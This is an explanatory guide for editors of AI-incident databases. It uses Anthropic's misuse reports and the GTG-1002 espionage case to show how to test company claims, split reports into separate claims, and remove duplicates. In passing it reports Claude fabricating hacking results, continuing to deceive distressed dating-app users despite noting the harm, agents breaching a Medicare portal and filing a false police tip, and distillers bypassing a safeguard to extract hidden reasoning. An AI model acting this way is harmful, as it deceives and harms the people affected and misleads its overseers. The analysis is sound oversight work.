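The same passage could also hurt Anthropic. The victims might sue, and a regulator might ask why the company didn't stop the hackers sooner. Anthropic could therefore gain or lose from the passage, and there is no general rule for which interest is stronger. In drug reporting, law firms and rival manufacturers can also profit from reports of harm, but the drug's maker rarely can.

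### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The cases above come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian espionage campaign and a network of fake dating apps.

Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This is *selective disclosure*, publishing part of what one knows and withholding the rest. Readers can learn from such a report that certain things happened, but not how often. For example, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone who read only the five biology cases would get a much darker idea of what such scientists do with Claude.

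The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, carried by WDBO, noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that fall and that one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evidence that Anthropic catches abusers could have helped it both to sell shares and to answer that warning.

Timing is weak evidence of motive, though. Anthropic could have chosen the publication date in response to a resignation two days earlier, but it can't have written a long report on eight months of investigations in that time. It had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025. The share sale matters more, but it doesn't give the company a simple reason to exaggerate, because investors want a powerful product and also dislike legal risk.

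Looking at individual claims is more informative than looking at the date:

| Claim in the report | How it could help Anthropic | How it could hurt Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from one case of model copying, no misuse involved Fable or Mythos, its most powerful models | Suggests that its newest products are safe | Concedes that people abused the other models it sells |
| Claude gave a bird-flu researcher mainly clerical help | Plays down its part in dangerous research | Admits to thousands of messages over several weeks |
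| The Chinese company Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to another US company's model, judging it less protected | Compares Fable favourably with a rival | Zhipu also turned to Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, for the same reason |
| Fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Shows that it can uncover a large fraud | Claude talked to at least 25,000 people under false identities |

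### The allegations of model copying

Anthropic has the clearest interest in the part of the report about *distillation*, training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) classes such copying as AI misuse. If it is misuse, it is an unusual kind, because the company that reports it is also the alleged victim, a competitor of the accused and the holder of most of the evidence.

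In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accused seven companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed their customers' questions to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. A business that believes this has good reason to stop using Moonshot and DeepSeek.

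Anthropic also wanted governments to act. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, suggested to Fox News that naming the companies could prompt "thoughtful government action". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) warns that some possible actions would serve AI companies better than the public. AI companies have themselves drawn on open-source software and other people's writing, but if the law treated distillation as theft, they could gain something like ownership of their models' answers and use it against legitimate competitors.

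The people who deny the allegations are interested parties too, so their denials need the same checks as the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who calls the claims an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian used to lead a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic accused less than three months after the article. *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (Lyngaas) reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the US government's version of the charge.

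### Whether the US agencies had separate evidence

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The advisory may be *independent corroboration* of Anthropic's report, depending on whether the agencies had evidence that did not derive from Anthropic.

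The US government and Anthropic both gain if people believe the copying allegations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies' advisory describes the copying as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". Lyngaas reports that the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over such campaigns.

Parts of the advisory go beyond what Anthropic published:

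- It names StepFun, which is not among Anthropic's seven companies, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are.
- It covers the copying of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose customer records Anthropic doesn't hold.
- It alleges that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports. Anthropic's account of Moonshot concerns mostly traffic to a different family of models, Opus.

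These differences show that the agencies didn't simply copy Anthropic's published findings, but they don't show that the agencies had their own evidence. OpenAI and Google had already reported distillation and could have supplied details. Anthropic had given its earlier findings to the government, according to Fox News, and may have shared more than it published.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a detailed account of the advisory, mentions industry disclosures and a technical report by DeepSeek among the material it cites. It does not give a source for the findings about each company. One finding is that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, a change Anthropic was well placed to see in its own records. The agencies may also have had intercepted messages or informants, which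 they would have good reason not to mention.

Without knowing more, an editor should treat the advisory as a sign that three agencies found the allegations credible, but not as a second observation of the copying. The advisory does deserve some credit for restraint. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this hedged claim stops short of saying that Beijing directed the campaigns, which would have been more useful to a government considering sanctions.

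When US officials made the claim about Kimi K3 in July, several AI experts objected that the officials had offered no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). A Moonshot employee added that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train it. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers from the start, but a weaker one against the use of those answers in the last stage of training, which can be much shorter.

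Other apparent support also originates with the companies. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation, but the evidence she cited consisted of disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. She also said that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, which is less convenient for the companies. SCSP is a think tank that wants to protect the American lead in AI, yet its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* labels Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. According to ASIS International, a congressional committee found that Chinese users were still reaching American models through resellers and other intermediaries. This supports the claim that a route existed, but doesn't establish which companies used it or for what.

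An accusation can end up recorded as fact once it enters a database. In the OECD monitor's entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), the first sentence of the machine-written summary states that US agencies "have accused" the companies. The next refers to "this industrial-scale theft" and asserts that it violates intellectual property rights. Sokhansanj argues that distillation probably isn't theft under current law.

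### Whether outsiders can check the claims

Combs quotes an unnamed critic on X who dismissed the September report as more "stuff that cannot be verified" and blamed the media for repeating it. Combs also mentions a broader accusation that AI companies generate panic to show off how powerful their models are.

The charge is largely right about the biology cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological agents, so an outsider has almost nothing to investigate. The charge is less fair in the fraud and hacking cases. For the dating apps, Anthropic published brand names, web domains and a server address. These are *indicators of compromise*, technical traces that others can look for in their own systems. Outsiders can use them to confirm that the apps existed, but not that Claude wrote the messages.

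Forrester's commentary on an earlier Anthropic report defends such disclosures. It argues that only the AI companies can see how attackers use their models, so defenders would lose this information if the companies published nothing. Anthropic similarly argues that it may see a propaganda campaign during preparation, while a social media company sees it once the posts are circulating. Forrester acknowledges the commercial motive ("It is marketing"), but it also has an interest of its own, since it sells advice to the security managers it urges to use these reports when asking for bigger budgets.

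The critics and the defenders can both be right. A report may help a company's sales and still contain a server address that a hospital ought to block. The hospital can act on the address without accepting anything else in the report, because blocking a harmless server usually causes little disruption.

### Admissions against interest

A common rule for judging sources is to give more trust to statements that hurt the speaker. Under a version of this rule, American courts may admit a second-hand statement from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the witness that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

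The rule works only if the statement harms the speaker more than it benefits them. It works better if the facts were unlikely to come out anyway, since confessing to something a journalist is about to publish does the speaker little additional harm. The September report contains several apparent admissions, but not all of them meet these conditions.

In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers, including some at military institutes, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. Anthropic uses the biology cases to argue that companies need to verify their users, keep some records of what those users do and offer the most sensitive biological abilities only through trusted-access programmes. The failed ban is good evidence for that policy, so the fact that it is embarrassing to admit adds little to the admission's credibility. The admission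 is still probably true, because Anthropic had the records and such failures are common.

The admission about Claude's hidden reasoning is even less damaging to Anthropic than it looks. Anthropic concedes that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a safeguard and recovered Claude's full reasoning, which is normally hidden. In July, Sokhansanj had written that a trade-secret claim against distillers would look different if they could obtain such reasoning, but that there was no evidence they had. Two months later, Anthropic's admission supplied that missing evidence for the legal case against its competitors.

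The dating apps are a better example. Claude stayed in its assigned role in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning and carried on anyway. A lawyer for one of those users could quote this against Anthropic. Anthropic offers the excuse that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, but it is hard to find a benefit large enough to explain why it would invent the failure.

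Even a genuine admission is evidence only for the statement that damages the company. It is no reason to believe Anthropic's estimate, elsewhere in the report, that Claude gave the bird-flu researcher only limited help. Readers may stop checking a company's claims of success once it has been frank about one failure.

### Late disclosure by AI companies

In 2026, AI companies also had to report incidents that their own AI agents had caused. Nobody had used the agents to cause harm, so these incidents weren't misuse. They are a useful contrast with misuse because the company is at fault and has no hacker or foreign competitor to blame.

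An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

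Anthropic informed the authorities and other affected AI companies about the covert research platform in May, as soon as its first investigation ended, while the people affected by the two agent incidents waited two months or more to be told. Comparing publication dates alone would be unfair, since Anthropic also took about four months to publish the platform case.

Part of that wait may be due to slow detection rather than a decision to keep quiet. Anthropic has a team that looks for abusive customers, but AI companies may have searched less hard for misconduct by their own agents. To tell the two apart, an editor needs to record when the event happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the people affected.

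## Splitting a report into separate claims

A report of AI misuse usually makes several claims, and the same evidence rarely supports all of them. In the cloned-voice scam, the father's bank statement shows that he sent the money, but not who called him or whether software produced the voice. An editor who asks only whether the father is credible has to accept or reject all three claims together.

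### Seven claims to separate

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | Network logs, bank records, recordings | Victims; companies whose services the actor used |
| These were the victims and this was the damage | Investigations of what the actor took or changed | Victims, their insurers and their regulators |
| This actor did it | Links to a known group's servers, payment trails, intercepted messages | Intelligence agencies, police, security firms |
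| The actor used AI | Account records and logs of requests to the model | The AI company, or the actor if the model ran on the actor's own computers |
| AI did this share of the work | A full record of what both AI and people did, and a definition of "work" | The AI company has part of it and the actor has the rest |
| AI added this much capability | A comparison with what the actor could have done without AI | Usually nobody, until someone runs a test |
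| It was the first of its kind | A definition of the kind, and a search of earlier cases | Anyone can search the published cases; nobody can see all the others |

Some of these claims depend on others. If no event occurred, the rest of the report fails, and if nobody used AI, it can't have done most of the work. The claim about the actor's identity doesn't depend on any of the claims about AI.

A report can be unlikely to be entirely true even if each of its claims is probably true. If each of the seven claims has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all seven are true is $0.9^7$, or about 48%.

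### The GTG-1002 report

All seven claims appear in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. The company had detected hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to try to break into the networks of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into "a handful".

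Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, called it the first documented case of its kind, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

### The event and its victims

Anthropic's logs are good evidence that someone used Claude to attempt these break-ins. They are weaker evidence of the damage, because of the errors Anthropic admitted. If Claude reported finding secret data, for example, the data may have been public. The logs should also contain the output the hacking tools returned to Claude, which is more reliable than Claude's summaries. But only a victim can say how sensitive the stolen data was or whether the intruders came back later by another route.

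Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" the successful intrusions, without explaining how. It notified affected organisations but did not name them.

Much of the early criticism was about the lack of indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, suggested that Anthropic had left them out because it didn't want to be "called out", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer asked the company for technical information and got no answer. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them.

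This criticism is relevant to whether the event occurred and who the victims were. It is also relevant to who did it, since other researchers could have compared the hackers' servers with those of known Chinese groups. It has little to do with the claims about AI because, as with the fake dating apps, indicators can't show what Claude did.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company was sharing indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, repeated this under oath in December, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Lying to Congress under oath is a crime, so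 the testimony makes it even less likely that Anthropic invented the attack. But it is still testimony from the same company, and Graham runs a different team from the one that investigated the attack.

Anthropic did publish indicators with its September 2026 report, which security experts largely applauded, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). Those indicators concern later operations and can't confirm this one.

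### The attribution to China

In a shorter post of the same title, published the same day as the full report, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attribution. Neither document gave the reasons, a gap that SC Media criticised. Klein and Graham supplied some of the reasons afterwards:

- The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
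- The targets matched the known interests of Chinese intelligence.
- The operators kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and stopped work for weekends and holidays.

The office hours would fit many people in China who don't work for the state, and another country's hackers could imitate them. The infrastructure could be much better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it, and Klein told CyberScoop that there was more he couldn't disclose. An intelligence agency with its own sources could confirm or contradict the attribution, but SC Media noted at the time that none had publicly corroborated it.

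MITRE, an American non-profit, lists the campaign in its public catalogue of hacking techniques. It uses the weaker phrase "likely China nexus" and cites the same reference for nearly every line, so its entry is not a second observation. In September 2026, Anthropic itself called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". That may be shorthand, and the company didn't announce a change in its assessment.

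Two critics questioned why Chinese state hackers would use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally build its own system than use an American one whose owner was likely to catch it. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. The Stack reported that a security researcher known as The Grugq asked why China's hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. These doubts are reasonable but are weak evidence against the attribution. Spies may want the best available tool, and Anthropic later described suspected Russian state hackers who also used Claude.

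Anthropic had a particular interest in this claim. In the testimony, Graham urged Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. At the same hearing, a congressman cited the attack as a reason not to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China. That argument would be much weaker if the hackers were an ordinary criminal gang, even if everything Anthropic wrote about Claude were true.

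### The use of AI and its share of the work

Anthropic's records are most useful for establishing whether the hackers used Claude at all. The security firm Volexity had no such records when it reported in October 2025 that another group was using language models. As quoted by The Stack, it warned that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence" of this, and it relied on a combination of clues, including that group's nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could look at the accounts directly. Most of the named critics of the GTG-1002 report disputed how much AI had mattered rather than whether the hackers had used it.

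The figure of 80 to 90% is much harder to support. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but published no count of tasks. It also changed what the figure was a percentage of:

- In the full report, it is a share of "tactical work".
- In Anthropic's shorter post, it is a share of "the campaign".
- In Graham's written testimony, it is a share of the campaign's "tasks".
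- In Graham's spoken testimony, it is a share of "the work that previously required humans to do".

Claude's share of the work could be very different depending on whether the total includes building the software framework that directed it. Klein told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part of the operation, and that people did it. In an invented example, people spend 200 hours building the framework, then 10 hours supervising Claude while it works for 300 hours. Claude's share of the hours is 97% without the building work and 59% with it.

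Hours are also a crude measure. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Claude's work took up at least 86% of that time, but the person made the most important decision. According to the shorter post, people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

Anthropic's logs are not enough to settle the matter, even with a fixed definition. The company acknowledged that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude, so it had no direct record of the time people spent building the framework, checking results or using other tools, all of which would count toward a total.

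Anthropic cited the pace of requests as part of its argument. A day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" in the shorter post to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing each request, so something automated was sending them. But the framework could do that by following fixed rules, so we can't tell from the rate how much Claude decided for itself.

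Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the figure for a different reason. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would give these attackers "what they want 90% of the time" when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. His question confuses the share of tasks Claude carried out with its success rate. Claude could have carried out 90% of the tasks and done many of them badly, which would fit Anthropic's account of invented results and mostly failed attacks.

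Two academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* objected more carefully, though neither offered a different measurement. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the need to correct Claude's mistakes pointed to advanced automation rather than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated.

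Klein partly agreed with the critics, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that many kinds of hackers had adopted the same way of working. This makes a high degree of automation in the earlier case easier to believe, but doesn't verify the percentage.

### The capability that AI added

Beaumont's other complaint was that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Ars Technica compared the use of AI with Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been around for decades, and Mitrokotsa thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. This criticism concerns *uplift*, meaning how much more harm the hackers could do with AI than without it. It doesn't affect the claim about how much of the work Claude did, because Claude could run most of an attack with old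 tools.

Anthropic agreed about the tools. The November report said that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The company's claim was about speed and scale. Graham gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had let one operator do the work of a ten-person team.

That is a claim about what would have happened without Claude, so it needs a comparison that the logs don't contain. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". The estimate should also allow for the time people spent checking Claude's invented results, but Anthropic did not publish the calculation.

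The low success rate, which Ars Technica raised as another reason for doubt, is weak evidence about uplift on its own. Suppose a hacker could attack five organisations by hand and get into two, or attack 30 with AI and get into four. With AI, the success rate falls from 40% to 13%, but the number of victims doubles. The low rate would count against uplift if the hacker could have got into four or more organisations by hand in the same time, but nobody outside the group knows whether that was possible.

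Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial" but that AI directing so much of the sequence was new. If he is right, Beaumont's claim about the tools and Anthropic's claim about the scale can both be true.

### The claim to be first

Whether GTG-1002 was the first case of its kind depends mainly on what kind of case one means. Hackers with suspected links to China had used AI before, in cases that Volexity and OpenAI both published in October. Hackers had also used Claude in break-ins before, in a case that Anthropic described that summer.

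Anthropic's claim was narrower. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". It didn't define "largely" or "at scale", and the claim depends on AI's share of the work, which is uncertain. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the same campaign "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", and a partially autonomous attack might not count as "largely executed without human intervention".

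The word "documented" makes the claim easier to check, because anyone can search for an earlier published case. It also makes the claim less informative, because a similar attack using another company's model could have gone unnoticed or unpublished, and Anthropic would have had no way to see it.

### Common errors

Readers can give a weak claim too much credit because it appears alongside a well-supported one. Anthropic knows better than anyone whether the hackers used Claude, and a reader who rightly trusts it on that may also accept its figure for AI's share of the work or its attribution to China, even though those claims depend partly on events outside Anthropic's systems.

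The reverse error is to reject a strong claim because the same report contains a weak one. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. Meta published such models, so LeCun had an interest too. Even if he was right about Anthropic's motive, that would be no reason to doubt that the break-ins happened. Likewise, the error about requests per second weakens one argument for autonomy but has no bearing on whether there were victims.

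AI's share of the work is also a separate claim from uplift. In written testimony, Graham treated them as the same by offering the 80 to 90% figure as an example of how Claude could replace a ten-person team. If an ordinary script could have done the same tasks equally quickly, Claude's share would still be 80 to 90%, but the uplift would be close to zero.

Claims can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Anthropic reported about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions, but CyberScoop wrote in its opening paragraph that the hackers used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Graham testified that the targets belonged to "foreign governments and global companies", some of which may be American. Lee's account of that hearing, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, called them "approximately 30 US targets". An editor can avoid this by copying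 the number, the unit and the verb from the original.

A hedge attached to one claim may not cover the others. The AI Incident Database titled its entry "Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code for Autonomous Cyber Espionage". The word "reportedly" applies to the use of Claude Code, which is among the best-supported claims in the case. The link to the Chinese state comes before the hedge, so it reads as established fact.

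## Tracing reports to their origin and removing duplicates

Once an editor has split a report into claims, the next job is to work out how it relates to the other reports on file. Suppose a database receives three documents about the cloned-voice scam: a police bulletin, a newspaper story based on the bulletin, and a magazine feature that describes this call and five others. The editor could make three different mistakes:

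- **Counting the bulletin and the newspaper story as two scams.** They describe the same event, so they belong in one incident.
- **Treating the newspaper story as confirmation of the bulletin.** The reporter relied on the police, so the claim still has only one source.
- **Counting the magazine feature as one scam.** It describes six, and the database already has one of them.

Correcting one of these mistakes doesn't correct the others. An editor can merge 34 reports into a single incident and still wrongly believe that 34 sources support it.

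### Matching two reports of one event

If two reports give the same police case number, the editor can merge them at once. Most pairs share only vaguer details, so the editor has to estimate how likely unrelated reports would be to agree on them by chance.

The standard method dates from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to Splink, the record-matching software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, defines two probabilities for each field, such as the date or the place. The first, $m$, is the probability that the field agrees when both reports describe the same event. It is usually below 1 because reporters make errors. The second, $u$, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the reports describe different events.

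A field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by $m/u$. A field that disagrees multiplies them by $(1-m)/(1-u)$, which is normally less than 1. In an invented example, an editor compares the police bulletin with a second report of a voice-clone scam:

| Field | Do the reports agree? | $m$ | $u$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state | Yes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Month | Yes | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
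| Relative the caller imitated | Yes | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 |
| Amount lost | No | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The multipliers come to about 138. The editor also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that two reports match before anyone compares their details. If the AI Incident Database's 6,173 reports were spread evenly, at about four per incident, a random pair would match about once in 1,900 tries. The real figure is higher because a few incidents have dozens of reports, so prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are a reasonable guess. Then

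$$\text{odds of a match} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 138 = 0.138, \qquad P(\text{match}) = \frac{0.138}{1 + 0.138} \approx 12\%.$$

The evidence has multiplied the odds of a match by 138, but the reports are still probably about different scams. They shouldn't be merged automatically, but a 12% chance of a match is too high to ignore. *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000) describes three possible outcomes for a pair: a link, a non-link, and a possible link, which is left undecided. This pair is a possible link, so it should go to a person, who might phone the police and learn that one report left out a second payment. If the amounts had agreed, the multiplier for the amounts would have been 70 and the probability of a match about 97%.

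Multiplying the fields together assumes that they are independent, which is often untrue of scams. If a gang phones fifty families in one state in the same month and always pretends to be a daughter, the fifty reports will match on state, month and claimed relationship because the same gang made the calls. The method would count those matches as three separate pieces of evidence that the reports are duplicates, and might merge reports from different families who each lost money.

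### Duplicate detection in drug-safety reports

The largest test of this approach is in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reactions to drugs and vaccines, which held 44 million reports in January 2026. It receives duplicates when, for example, a doctor and a nurse report the same patient, or several companies each enter the same case from a medical journal. Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, mention 20 reports of a very rare reaction that turned out to describe one case.

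Researchers tested vigiMatch, the matching program that VigiBase uses, on reports from 2000 to 2010. It flagged as likely duplicates 2.5% of the reports that had enough information to compare, including 11% of those taken from published literature and 5% of those about deaths. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of this research, calculates that 2.5% of the whole database would be about 750,000 duplicates. This figure is rough because only half of the reports had enough information to compare, and many of the flags were wrong. Only 20% of reports from lawyers had enough information, so duplicates are especially hard to find in the reports that lawsuits generate.

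VigiMatch gives more weight to rare agreements. Two reports that name the same seldom-used drug score higher than two that name paracetamol. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, describe a new version that also reads dates in the free text and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence. They measured its *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, and its *recall*, the share of known duplicates that it flags:

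| | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, across test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

Almost half of the new version's flags for drugs are wrong. This is less bad than it sounds because true duplicates are so rare. The researchers ran the program on 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports to collect 100 flagged pairs, and 54 of those were duplicates, or about one in every 380 million pairs checked. Even so, nobody should delete reports because of a flag alone. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which developed the program, warns users in its guide *Deduplication through vigiMatch* that the flags mark suspected duplicates rather than confirmed ones.

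When Spain's drug regulator reviewed its groups of reports flagged as possible duplicates for the 2014 study, it found that 53% of the groups contained reports that were related but not duplicates. These included reports about two patients of the same doctor, two reactions in one patient, and twins. In AI misuse, reports from two families cheated by the same gang would be similarly related, and an editor should link their records without merging them.

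The preprint of the new study, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025), reports a more worrying result from one African country, where the older version of the detection method flagged 42,933 pairs among 19,042 reports. Deleting the suspected duplicates would have removed 30% of the reports, but a doctor who checked 15 of the pairs found no duplicates. The doctor also found none in 15 pairs from a second African country. The preprint and the journal article have different titles and years, so a careless reader could count them as two studies.

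The older version judged how rare each drug and reaction was from worldwide figures. If two reports shared a drug that was rare worldwide but routine in their country, it therefore treated the drug as strong evidence of a match. The new version uses each country's own rates. In two samples of 15 pairs, 6 and 13 were correct. An AI incident database could repeat the error if it used English-language news to estimate how often unrelated reports share a detail by chance. A scam script that is unusual in America may be common in another country, and the software would then merge reports from different victims.

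VigiMatch puts three or more reports in one group only if every pair matches. Otherwise, if the magazine feature matched both the father's scam and an unrelated one in another state, the software would merge the two scams. The Centre keeps the most complete report in each group as the master. This is sensible for counting patients, but an editor who wants to know where a claim came from should also keep the earliest first-hand report, because the longest article may be a rewrite.

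### Matching in the AI databases

Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about one incident often appear months or years apart, with news stories first and analysis later, so the OECD monitor's four-day window for grouping articles probably splits single incidents across several entries. The monitor later searches for similar entries, which should catch some of these duplicates, but some remained among its entries on chatbots and self-harm.

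Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so many go unreported. This may be right for totals, but it doesn't help with comparisons, since an incident that leads to a trial will generate new entries for years, while one that the press covers for only a week will not.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested software that could help the AI Incident Database's editors decide which incident a new report belongs to. Like the OECD monitor's duplicate search, the software compares texts as lists of numbers. It then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the report. The test used an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The correct incident was among the top three suggestions for 98.2% of test reports. With titles alone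 the figure fell to 77.2%, and a traditional method based on shared words reached 58.4%.

Those results are good enough to save editors a lot of searching. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test doesn't show how well the software would recognise a new one. The software always ranks some existing incident first, even when none of them matches. The method is also likely to work best on articles that copy one another, which are the ones editors need the least help with.

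In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a more cautious process. Their registry covers AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a company's database, and it includes many failures and laboratory demonstrations as well as misuse. They searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. Software proposed links between candidates based on exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles. A curator reviewed each link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

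The registry has written rules for difficult cases. A campaign that uses many malicious files gets one record. If someone discloses a software flaw and criminals later exploit it, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of actual harm. The registry also stores each merge decision so that anyone who disagrees can undo it. A second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the first reviewer's labels. The paper gives no error rate for the merges.

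Merging reports within one database doesn't remove duplicates between databases. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, but did not remove incidents that appeared in more than one. They were studying how organisations respond to incidents, and their new categories of response made up 36.9%, 37.1% and 41.9% of the labels in the three collections. These percentages may be similar partly because the collections contain some of the same incidents, so the second and third may not independently confirm the first.

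### Entries that contain several events

Entries that bundle many incidents can distort a count far more than duplicates do. In Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot self-harm cases, the twelve matching entries in the AI Incident Database covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

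An editor who finds a bundled entry should first list the events that a reader could identify separately by victim, date or place, then create a record for each one that isn't already in the database. The magazine feature would add five scams, not six. If the source gives only a total, such as a bank's estimate that its customers received 4,000 cloned-voice calls, the editor should keep the figure as an estimate but leave it out of the incident count, because it would outweigh everything else in the database.

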